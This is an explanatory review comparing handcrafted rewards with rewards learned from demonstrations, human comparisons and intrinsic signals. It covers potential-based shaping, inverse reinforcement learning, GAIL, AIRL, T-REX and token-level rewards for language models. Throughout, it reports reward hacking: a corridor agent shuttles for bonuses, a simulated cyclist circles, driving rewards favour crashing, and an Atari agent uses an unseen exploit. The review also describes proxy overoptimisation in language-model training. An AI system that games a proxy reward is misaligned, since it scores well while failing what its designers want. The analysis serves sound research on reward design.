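# Learned rewards in place of handcrafted ones: demonstrations, human comparisons and intrinsic rewards compared

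## Handcrafted rewards and what a replacement has to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. After the system acts, a rule turns the result into a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that later attempts earn higher rewards. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and InstructGPT, an early language model that followed instructions, were both trained this way. The obvious way to get a reward rule is to have a programmer write it. Researchers have developed three alternatives: inferring a reward from demonstrations of the task, fitting one to people's comparisons of attempts, and letting the system compute one from its own experience or confidence. Whether any of these is an improvement depends on what goes wrong when people write rewards by hand.

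### Policies, rewards and returns

A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its action in each situation. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each step, or to each whole attempt. The *return* of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step adds 0.9³ = 0.729 to the return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so the designer's wishes affect the policy only through this sum. Because rewards are added up, a mildly good state can outweigh an excellent one if the system can stay in it long enough. This causes many of the problems with handwritten rewards.

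A *sparse reward* is zero at almost every step. For example, a robot might receive 1 when it has closed a drawer and 0 at every other moment. A *dense reward* gives informative feedback at most steps. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes both for tasks with a definite goal. It calls a reward for success alone "extremely sparse", because the system receives nothing until it reaches the goal. A common substitute is the negative distance to the goal, which rises with every step closer. A *handcrafted reward*, sparse or dense, is one that somebody has written as a formula or program instead of fitting it to data. The simulated walker in Gym-MuJoCo, a standard set of test tasks, has a typical handcrafted reward, which adds terms for surviving and moving forward and subtracts a penalty for effort.

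### The designer's dilemma

*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, advises designers to reward the outcome they want, not a particular way of achieving it. Few follow the advice, because a reward must both match the designer's intention and allow an algorithm to learn in reasonable time. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a reward with added hints may be easy to optimise but badly aligned, while a reward given only for completing the task may be well aligned but too sparse to learn from. Roy (2024) describes the same two requirements in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and notes that many researchers never have to satisfy them because most work uses benchmarks with a predefined reward function.

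A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, shows both halves of the problem. The system starts in cell 0 and can step left or right (a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is). Reaching cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and every other step gives 0. The discount is 0.9, so the direct route has a return of 0.729.

This reward specifies the goal exactly, but it gives no guidance until the system first reaches cell 4 by chance. Every attempt before that returns 0, whether it got to cell 3 or never left the start. Random steps reach cell 4 after 20 moves on average, but they take an average of 1,640 moves to reach a goal 40 cells away. If a robot must perform a long sequence of precise movements, random motion may never produce a success.

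So the designer adds a hint: 0.5 for every step right. *Shaping* is the general name for extra reward whose purpose is to speed up learning. Now each move in the right direction pays at once, and the direct route has a return of

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 × (0.5 + 1) = 2.45.

But the system can also keep stepping right and then left forever, collecting 0.5 on every second move, for a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63. Walking to cell 3 and then shuttling between cells 2 and 3 earns more, 3.08. The policy with the highest return never reaches the goal. The designer, watching the total reward climb during training, might mistake this for success.

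The shaped reward in the corridor is a *proxy reward*, meaning the reward the system optimises, as opposed to what people want. Shuttling is *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the proxy through behaviour its designers did not want. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) object that the term unfairly blames the system, which has correctly optimised a flawed function. Their objection is reasonable, since nothing in the corridor malfunctioned.

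Similar failures have occurred in practice. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a target. In a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they recall rewarding progress towards the goal without penalising movement away from it. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a football example in which a robot receives so much reward for touching the ball that scoring no longer matters.

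In the corridor, the goal route still earns the highest return if the bonus is below about 0.27. But this threshold depends on the discount factor as well as the task. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers it to about 0.02, because later rewards are discounted less and an endless series of small bonuses is worth far more. A bonus tuned for one discount factor may therefore not work for another.

### Hints that leave the goal alone

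Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem altogether. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to the next state s′ add the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A move to higher potential typically earns a bonus, and moving back down takes it away. In the corridor, let Φ be 0.5 times the cell number, except that Φ = 0 at the end of the attempt. The four steps to the goal then carry bonuses of 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and −1.5, which cancel after discounting: 0.45 + 0.36 + 0.2835 − 1.0935 = 0. The goal route is still worth 0.73, as it was without the bonuses. Going back and forth gains nothing, because the step right earns 0.45 and the step left loses 0.5, which is 0.45 after one step of discounting.

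| Behaviour | Success reward only | Plus 0.5 per step right | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to cell 4 | 0.73 | 2.45 | 0.73 |
| Back and forth between cells 0 and 1 | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |
| To cell 3, then back and forth between 2 and 3 | 0 | 3.08 | 0 |

The cancellation is general. In the discounted sum, the potential of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's return from a given start shifts by that same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The hint still helps because it arrives early. From cell 2, a step right immediately adds 0.35 to the reward, and a step left subtracts 0.55.

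Ng and colleagues proved that adding potential-based shaping to any reward function leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that no other kind of additive bonus guarantees this without further assumptions about the task. Klassen goes through the proof of the first result. The Bellman equation defines the value of an action, assuming optimal actions afterwards, as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with every value lower by Φ(s). Since that amount does not depend on the action, the best action is the same in both tasks. The same identity holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

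This solution cannot correct a wrong reward, because the theorem preserves the goal the designer started with. Someone must also supply Φ, and a poor choice can slow learning, though it cannot change the goal. The ideal Φ, as Klassen points out, is the optimal value function, which is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. In the corridor, every correct step would then give a reward of 0 and every wrong step a negative one, so the system could identify the right move from a single step. But anyone who knows the optimal value function has already solved the task. For grid worlds, Ng and colleagues built Φ from a rough estimate of the number of steps remaining. The corresponding estimate for cooking a meal or answering a question well is much less clear.

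### What practitioners do

In practice, designers mostly choose rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people design rewards in one-hour sessions. The task was to get a simulated creature to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

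Participants could have used a correct reward function from the start, with 0 for the two hungry states and 1 for the other two. Every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted reward functions whose optimal policy failed the task in at least some layouts. Of the 30 submissions, 25 were sound when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were when they were in opposite corners.

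One participant judged being neither hungry nor thirsty best, being only hungry tolerable and being both worst, and so chose rewards of 1, 0.3 and −1, with −0.35 for being only thirsty. The optimal policy under those rewards is to stand at the water and drink for ever. As in the corridor example, a small reward that the creature can collect indefinitely is worth more than a risky walk to a larger one. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked states by how good they looked, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The researchers think this is the main cause of the invalid rewards.

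They also found that designers unknowingly fit a reward to the learning algorithm and settings they use. In a separate computational experiment, they trained a simple learning algorithm on 5,196 settings of the four numbers and ranked the settings by the creature's true performance. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely reshuffled the ranking. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Among the 22 human designers included in a related test, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. That criterion is rather generous, since it ignores which algorithm the participant had chosen. The study also used only one toy domain, and its "experts" included anyone who had passed a course covering reinforcement learning in depth; 17 of the 30 were doctoral students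 and 7 were undergraduates.

Knox and colleagues examined 19 published papers that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Thirteen clearly included shaping, such as bonuses for keeping to the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes, although a driver may need to change lanes when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. For nine papers, they could compute the returns of a trip in which the car drives well and then crashes halfway and a trip in which it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip with the crash a higher return.

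A further calculation exposed a flaw in the other two as well. Any such reward function implies a break-even crash rate, at which driving and staying parked have equal expected return. In an invented example where arriving is worth 10, crashing −5 and staying parked 0, driving breaks even when one trip in three succeeds, and at any higher success rate it beats staying parked. Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points of the nine papers into kilometres per collision and compared them with American accident statistics. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving had a higher expected return than staying parked at a crash rate about 2,000 times their estimate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The estimate is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, to which they say road standards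 should not apply.

One argument for a lenient crash penalty is that a system that still drives badly will respond to a large one by learning to stay parked, and never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that this is an argument about training, and that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving gets better. All eight teams that described their design process to them had used trial and error, which would catch spectacular loopholes but not a collision penalty of the wrong size.

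A more recent experiment measured how much work it takes to handcraft a reward. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple landing simulation, to match the preferences of an expert who had compared pairs of landings. Five saw the return that their weights gave each landing. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights reproduced the expert's choices. The group without the score changed the weights about 50 times on average, and systems trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of test runs. The group with the score made about 44 changes on average, and their systems landed on the pad in 63% of runs. The groups were tiny and the standard errors were about 20 percentage points each, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Still, the result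 suggests that another person's comparisons can help people write a reward.

### Three criteria and four premises

A replacement for handwritten rewards should do better on at least one of three criteria. *Fidelity* is how well the behaviour a reward favours matches what people want. The driving rewards failed on this. *Generality* is the range of tasks, settings and bodies over which a reward, or the method that produced it, works without anyone rebuilding it. A reward that is sound only when food and water are in adjacent corners has little generality, though a method could be general even if each reward it produces is good for only one task. *Scalability* is how the human labour and compute needed grow as tasks become more numerous or harder. Setting eight weights in one simple simulation took fifty rounds of adjustment, which suggests that handwritten rewards scale poorly. A reward can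 easily do well on one criterion and badly on another. The success flag in the corridor has perfect fidelity, but the compute needed to learn from it rises steeply as the corridor gets longer.

The case for learning rewards from people rests on four premises:

1. People cannot write down what they want as a reward function.
2. They can show it, by doing the task, or judge it, by comparing attempts.
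3. An algorithm can recover a reward function from what they show or judge.
4. Optimising the recovered reward yields the behaviour they wanted.

The studies of practitioners mostly concern the claim that people cannot write the reward down, and they support two different versions of it. In driving, the goal is unspecified because nobody has a complete list of what matters (progress, safety, comfort, the law, other road users) or the weights to put on each. In the hunger-and-thirst grid, four numbers specified the goal, and the participants who went wrong did so by adding hints to it. A learned reward would therefore have to supply the goal in driving, but in the grid it would only need to provide denser feedback, which a good potential function could do equally well. "Cannot" is too strong, since nearly half the participants got the grid right, and language models can now draft and revise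 reward code with little human effort.

The same literature offers some support for the idea that people can show or judge what they want. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it hard to score attempts consistently but sometimes find it easy to say which of two is better, as with the parked car and the crash. The easy comparisons may not be the ones that settle a difficult design question, however. Yu and colleagues also regard demonstrations and feedback as much more straightforward to ask for than a formula.

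Recovering a reward from such data is harder than it sounds. By Ng and colleagues' theorem, potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so a flawless demonstration fits the original reward and each of its shaped versions equally well. The recovered reward is also still a proxy, and like the corridor bonus, it can look harmless until it is fully optimised. Training can keep raising a proxy after the wanted quality has stopped keeping up with it, which researchers call overoptimisation.

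An *intrinsic reward* is one that the system computes from its own experience or outputs, without human labels or a task score. The classic example is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Intrinsic rewards don't need the second and third premises, because nobody demonstrates or judges anything and there is no human data from which to recover a reward. This also saves labour. The fourth premise is still needed, and it is harder to defend. When a reward comes from demonstrations or comparisons, what people want at least influences the number that the system maximises. It has no such influence on a reward for novelty or confidence, so the reward matches what people want only if some fact about the task makes it match, for instance that the exit of a maze is in the unexplored part.

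## Rewards inferred from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour with a high return. A policy can then be trained on the inferred reward function as it would be on a handwritten one. IRL is most clearly appealing for tasks such as driving, which many people can do but nobody can fully specify.

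### Copying actions and inferring rewards

A simpler way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Cloning needs no reward and no trial and error, but the recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator got into. A cloned policy that errs on 1% of its steps gets through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, and after an error it may be in a situation where it has no example to copy. A reward function can still score the options there, the advantage that Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) claim for IRL in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

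The difference shows in a small example, where someone chooses between two routes to work. Route A takes 4 steps, one of them through a wet cell, and Route B takes 6 steps, all dry. Over many mornings the walker takes Route B nine times in ten. A cloned policy copies that habit and keeps it however much roadworks lengthen Route B. IRL instead estimates how much the walker minds a step and how much a wet cell, and those estimates could then be used to predict how often the walker would still take Route B once it is longer.

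### Rewards under which the demonstrator is right

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), began by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the return that the demonstrator's policy earns from state s. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the Bellman equation. The immediate reward is the same whatever the action, so it drops out, and the policy is optimal exactly when, in every state,

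expected V after the demonstrator's action ≥ expected V after any other action.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the matrix form,

(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the rewards of the states, T_π contains the probabilities of moving from state to state under the demonstrator's policy, and T_a contains the corresponding probabilities for a policy that always takes action a. The product (I − γT_π)⁻¹R is the list of values V.

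In the five-cell corridor, with a demonstrator who always steps right, the condition reduces to four inequalities: V(1) ≥ V(0), V(2) ≥ V(0), V(3) ≥ V(1) and V(4) ≥ V(2). A reward of 1 for reaching cell 4 satisfies them, as does a penalty of 1 for every cell short of the goal. A reward of 0 everywhere also satisfies them, because every value is then 0. As *Inverse Optimization* (2021) points out, the all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one, and potential-based shaping adds infinitely many more candidates.

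The condition also does not favour dense rewards, since the sparse goal reward and the per-cell penalty both satisfy it. An algorithm that must return a single reward needs another rule for choosing one, and the later methods differ mainly in that rule.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) takes an equivalent version of the condition from Metelli and colleagues. This version uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more return the action leads to than the policy's usual behaviour from the same state. The demonstrator's own actions must have an advantage of 0, and all other actions an advantage of 0 or less.

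### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), narrowed the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. On the walk to work the features are steps and wet cells, with weights θ_step and θ_wet, so a trip earns

θ_step × (number of steps) + θ_wet × (number of wet cells).

The walker averages 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8 steps and 0.1 wet cells per trip. Any policy with the same two averages gets the same average return as the walker, whatever the weights are. A learner can therefore do as well as the demonstrator without learning the demonstrator's reward. The algorithm looks for weights on which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the gap is small. Each round requires a full run of reinforcement learning, so the method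 takes a lot of computation.

The reward at each step is computed from the features. If steps have a weight, every step earns or loses something, and that amount is inferred from the demonstrations. The designer still has to choose the features, and if ice is not among them, no number of demonstrations will produce a reward of this kind that penalizes stepping on ice.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that matching averages is ambiguous, because many policies can have the same averages. Only a mixture of policies can match a demonstrator who is not perfectly consistent. Always taking Route B gives 6 steps and no wet cells, and always taking Route A gives 4 steps and 1 wet cell, so neither matches the demonstrator's averages of 5.8 and 0.1. In larger problems many mixtures would match, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for picking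 one.

### Maximum entropy and the two routes

The rule that Ziebart and colleagues proposed was to take, from all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's averages, the one with the highest entropy. This is the distribution that has no preferences beyond those the averages require. When actions have predictable results, it has the form

P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z,

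where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.72 times as likely. The model thus expects a demonstrator who usually takes the better path and sometimes doesn't, so the walker's occasional trip along Route A is no contradiction.

Fitting the weights means making the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

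demonstrated features − expected features,

where the expected features are the averages that the model predicts under its current weights. Suppose both weights start at 0. The model then predicts each route half the time, for an average of 5 steps and 0.5 wet cells, so the gradient is (5.8 − 5, 0.1 − 0.5) = (0.8, −0.4). The updates stop once the model predicts Route B 90% of the time, which requires

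6θ_step − (4θ_step + θ_wet) = 2θ_step − θ_wet = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

One equation cannot determine two weights. The table lists three pairs of weights that satisfy it, with the prediction from each if Route B grows to 8 steps.

| θ_step | θ_wet | Chance of Route B at 6 steps | Chance of Route B at 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 90% | 90% |
| −1 | −4.20 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.88 | −0.44 | 90% | 98% |

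Plain gradient updates starting from zero end at the weights in the last row. The walker takes more steps than the untrained model predicts, so the updates raise the weight on steps along with the penalty for wet cells, and the fitted model describes someone who enjoys walking. A modeller can rule this out by requiring a negative weight on steps, but that constraint comes from the modeller's knowledge rather than the recordings.

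The pairs also differ in how dense a reward they produce. With weights (0, −2.20), the reward is zero outside the wet cell, while (−1, −4.20) gives a nonzero reward at every step. More varied recordings would help narrow down the weights. For example, the walker's choices with the 8-step version of Route B would supply a second equation.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to trips with many different destinations, using 12 weeks of data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The features were 22 counts, such as miles by type of road and turns by direction. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival inverse reinforcement learning method. The model got at least 90% of the route right on 53.0% of trips, compared with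 43.1% for the fastest route and 50.8% for the rival method. These gains were modest, though Ziebart and colleagues report that they were statistically significant.

The fitted model assigns a penalty to every road segment, so the reward is dense. The penalty includes a fixed 1.4 seconds per segment, a term that a designer would probably not have thought to specify by hand. But the method needed a complete map of more than 300,000 segments, because the normalizing constant Z and the expected features are both sums over possible paths.

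### A discriminator as the source of reward

No such map exists for a robot arm or a video game. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also considered inferring a reward first to be indirect when the aim is only to get a policy. Their method, GAIL, trains two networks against each other, the policy and a *discriminator*. The discriminator takes a single step (a state and the action taken there) and outputs D, the probability that the step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. (Some papers define D the other way round.) The policy receives more reward for steps with a higher D, and the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest attempts.

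The best possible discriminator, in the form that *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) gives, is

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)),

where ρ_E and ρ_π measure how often the demonstrator and the policy take action a in state s. GAIL's usual reward is −log(1 − D), after adjusting the formula in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) to the present meaning of D.

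The discriminator needs no handpicked features, and it supplies a dense signal because it can score any individual step. In the walk-to-work example, suppose the policy still takes each route half the time. The demonstrator takes Route A on 10% of trips and Route B on 90%, so D is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 on Route A and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 on Route B.

| How often the policy takes Route B | D on Route A | Reward per step | D on Route B | Reward per step |
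|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

While the policy differs from the demonstrator, the reward pushes it towards Route B. But Route A's dry cells score as low as its wet one, because the discriminator D depends on how often the policy and the demonstrator visit each cell, not on why the demonstrator avoids it.

Once the policy behaves like the demonstrator, the two visit frequencies are equal, D is 0.5 everywhere, and every step earns 0.69, so the reward no longer provides a training signal. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes GAIL's objective as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies, which is zero when they coincide. This is fine if the goal was a policy, but useless or worse if the goal was a reward. A new policy trained from scratch on 0.69 per step would earn 4.2 on Route B and 2.8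 on Route A, and would earn even more by walking in circles. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not classify GAIL as a full IRL method.

### AIRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contest between two networks and changed the discriminator so that a reward would remain at the end. In their method, AIRL, the discriminator must have the form

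D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is the part that the network learns. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

At convergence D is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now means exp f = π, so f = log π(a|s). On the walk to work, f is ln 0.9 = −0.11 for turning into Route B, ln 0.1 = −2.30 for turning into Route A, and 0 wherever there is only one way to go. The difference between the two turns is 2.20, the same as in the maximum-entropy fit.

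So f remains, but it contains only the demonstrator's choice at the fork. If Route B is lengthened to 8 steps, f still favours it by 2.20, exactly as the cloned policy would. Fu and colleagues show that f at this point is the advantage of each action under the demonstrator's policy. They call such a reward *entangled* because it mixes what the demonstrator wants with the layout of the place where the demonstrations were recorded.

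To separate the two, they split f into

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The terms in h have the form of potential-based shaping. The idea is that h should soak up whatever is merely shaping and leave the real reward in g. If actions have predictable results, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect, then g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant. Under those conditions the dense guidance comes from h, which says how promising each state is, while g may be as sparse as the true reward was. In small random tasks with 16 states, Fu and colleagues could recover the true reward in this way, and in larger simulations their state-only rewards survived changes to the environment that defeated GAIL.

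Two one-way routes do not meet the condition on connections, so AIRL cannot distinguish between the weight pairs in the earlier table either. The constant also matters when attempts can differ in length, because adding the same amount to every step can change whether a short route or a long one has the higher total reward.

### Demonstrators who do the task badly

The methods so far assume the demonstrator is competent. The maximum-entropy model allows for slips but cannot distinguish them from preferences. If the walker is half asleep and picks a route at random, the fit gives 2θ_step − θ_wet = 0, meaning that avoiding a wet cell is worth exactly two extra steps. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same effect in a navigation task. One flawed demonstration crosses some grass, the algorithm lowers the cost of grass to make the path look optimal, and the change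 affects the planned route elsewhere. GAIL has the same weakness, since a policy that matches a poor demonstrator's visits is also poor.

Sometimes nobody can give a good demonstration. Brown and colleagues mention a non-expert moving a robot through a household chore by hand, and complex video games that even fairly good players cannot play optimally. Their method, T-REX, also requires a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It trains a network to give each state a reward such that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher total rewards. Because this reward is fitted to the ranking, rather than chosen to make the demonstrations look optimal as in standard IRL, it may still hold for attempts better than any demonstrated.

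Suppose someone ranks three walks from best to worst: the dry 6-step route, the wet 4-step route and a dry 8-step detour. Ranking the first above the second requires 2θ_step > θ_wet, and ranking the second above the third requires θ_wet > 4θ_step. Together these conditions make θ_step negative and put the penalty for a wet cell between the penalties for two and four steps. All three weight pairs in the earlier table violate these conditions, and so does the all-zero reward, under which all walks tie. The worst walk was especially informative because it set an upper limit on the wet-cell penalty.

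Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 recordings of a program playing at successive stages of its training and ranked them by true score. They then trained a reward network on 6,000 pairs of short clips from these recordings (2,000 pairs of longer clips for the racing game Enduro), with the score and number of lives hidden. A new policy trained only on the learned reward beat the best recording's score in seven of the eight games and more than doubled it in four.

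| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from observation | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |

In Hero the policy scored nothing. In Pong the reward network learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert the learned reward predicted the true score badly. The enormous Q*bert score came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the recordings, so it is weak evidence of how well the reward captured the game. The sampling of clips also helped, because the clip from the better game never started earlier than the one from the worse game. This biased the network towards a reward that rises as a game goes on, which suits most Atari games but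 might not suit other tasks. Each score is the best average from three training runs.

True scores also give ideal rankings. When Brown and colleagues instead asked online workers to compare the recordings, the majority chose correctly for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. With recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human in three of five games.

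These results are from 2019, and GAIL's zeros reflect how poorly adversarial methods of that period performed on video games. The comparison was also somewhat unequal, because T-REX had rankings and GAIL did not. But T-REX is designed to use rankings, which are a kind of human comparison, and most of its improvement over the demonstrator comes from somebody's judgement of which attempts were better.

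### Token rewards from expert text

IRL has come back into use with language models, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually train on expert text by *supervised fine-tuning*, which is behaviour cloning because it raises the probability of each expert token given the ones before it. Two projects from 2025 tried to infer a reward from the same text and use it to improve on cloning.

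Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that a fine-tuned model already contains such a reward. They prove that fine-tuning, with no discounting and no additional penalty on the reward, optimises the same objective as an existing IRL method called IQ-Learn. It follows that

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where π is the fine-tuned model, r a reward that explains the expert text, and V a value function. The log-probability of each token is therefore a shaped version of r, and anyone with the model can read off a dense reward at no extra cost.

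Using a token's log-probability under the fine-tuned model directly as its reward favors short answers, because log-probabilities are never positive and each additional token lowers the total. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability of the same token under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second half of training gets a reward of ln 2 = 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2 gets -0.69. The model then writes its own answers, and each token's score is the sum of the rewards from that token on.

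They fine-tuned four base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples and then applied the reward to the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the new answers with those of the fine-tuned model. Across three benchmarks, the new answers won between 55% and 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Two earlier methods that also use only demonstrations, SPIN and GSIL, won between 51% and 61%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the new method scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than fine-tuning, though GSIL scored slightly higher still on one model.

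If the reward only restates the fine-tuned model, then the policy that maximises it, with the usual entropy bonus, is the fine-tuned model itself. Any improvement has to come from what the recipe adds, and an ablation supports this. Without the halfway copy, win rates on AlpacaEval fell from 57–67% to 45–51%, no better than fine-tuning and in most cases worse. The useful signal therefore seems to be the direction in which the model was still improving, more than the reward identified in the proof. Li and colleagues also tried giving the whole reward at the last token. The dense version won more often in every comparison, by 14 points for the Mistral model on AlpacaEval but by only about 1 to 3 points for the other three.

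*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to step-by-step solutions. A discriminator trained to separate expert text from model text would learn to recognise style, so the positive examples include both expert solutions and model solutions that reach the expert's final answer. The negative examples are model solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with errors inserted. Each token's reward is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, and training alternates between the discriminator and the model.

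The experiment compared three scoring densities: a score on the last token only (sparse), on every 15th token (interval), and on every token (dense). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on withheld questions in school mathematics (GSM8K), mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and clinical reasoning (MedReason).

| Task and model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
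| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
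| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

The sparse reward beats fine-tuning in seven of the nine rows, and the dense reward beats it in four. Only the mathematics gains are large. The sparse reward's other four wins are by less than two points, and each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Sorting the examples also relies on comparing final answers with a reference, which is close to what an automatic answer checker does. The mathematics gains may come as much from that comparison as from the experts' reasoning.

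Fanconi and colleagues found the dense scores more useful for locating errors and choosing between solutions than for training. When they changed a single number or operator in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in the dense reward was within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 sampled solutions improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the Qwen model whose accuracy had fallen to 38.4% after dense training, but its accuracy was still well below that achieved with ordinary fine-tuning.

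The two projects used dense rewards differently, which may be why their findings on whether such rewards help seem to conflict. Li and colleagues kept the reward fixed and gave each token its own credit. Fanconi and colleagues kept retraining the discriminator and averaged its token scores over the whole answer before updating the model, so the model got no signal about which token to change. Their dense reward also passed on more of the discriminator's mistakes, and in some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

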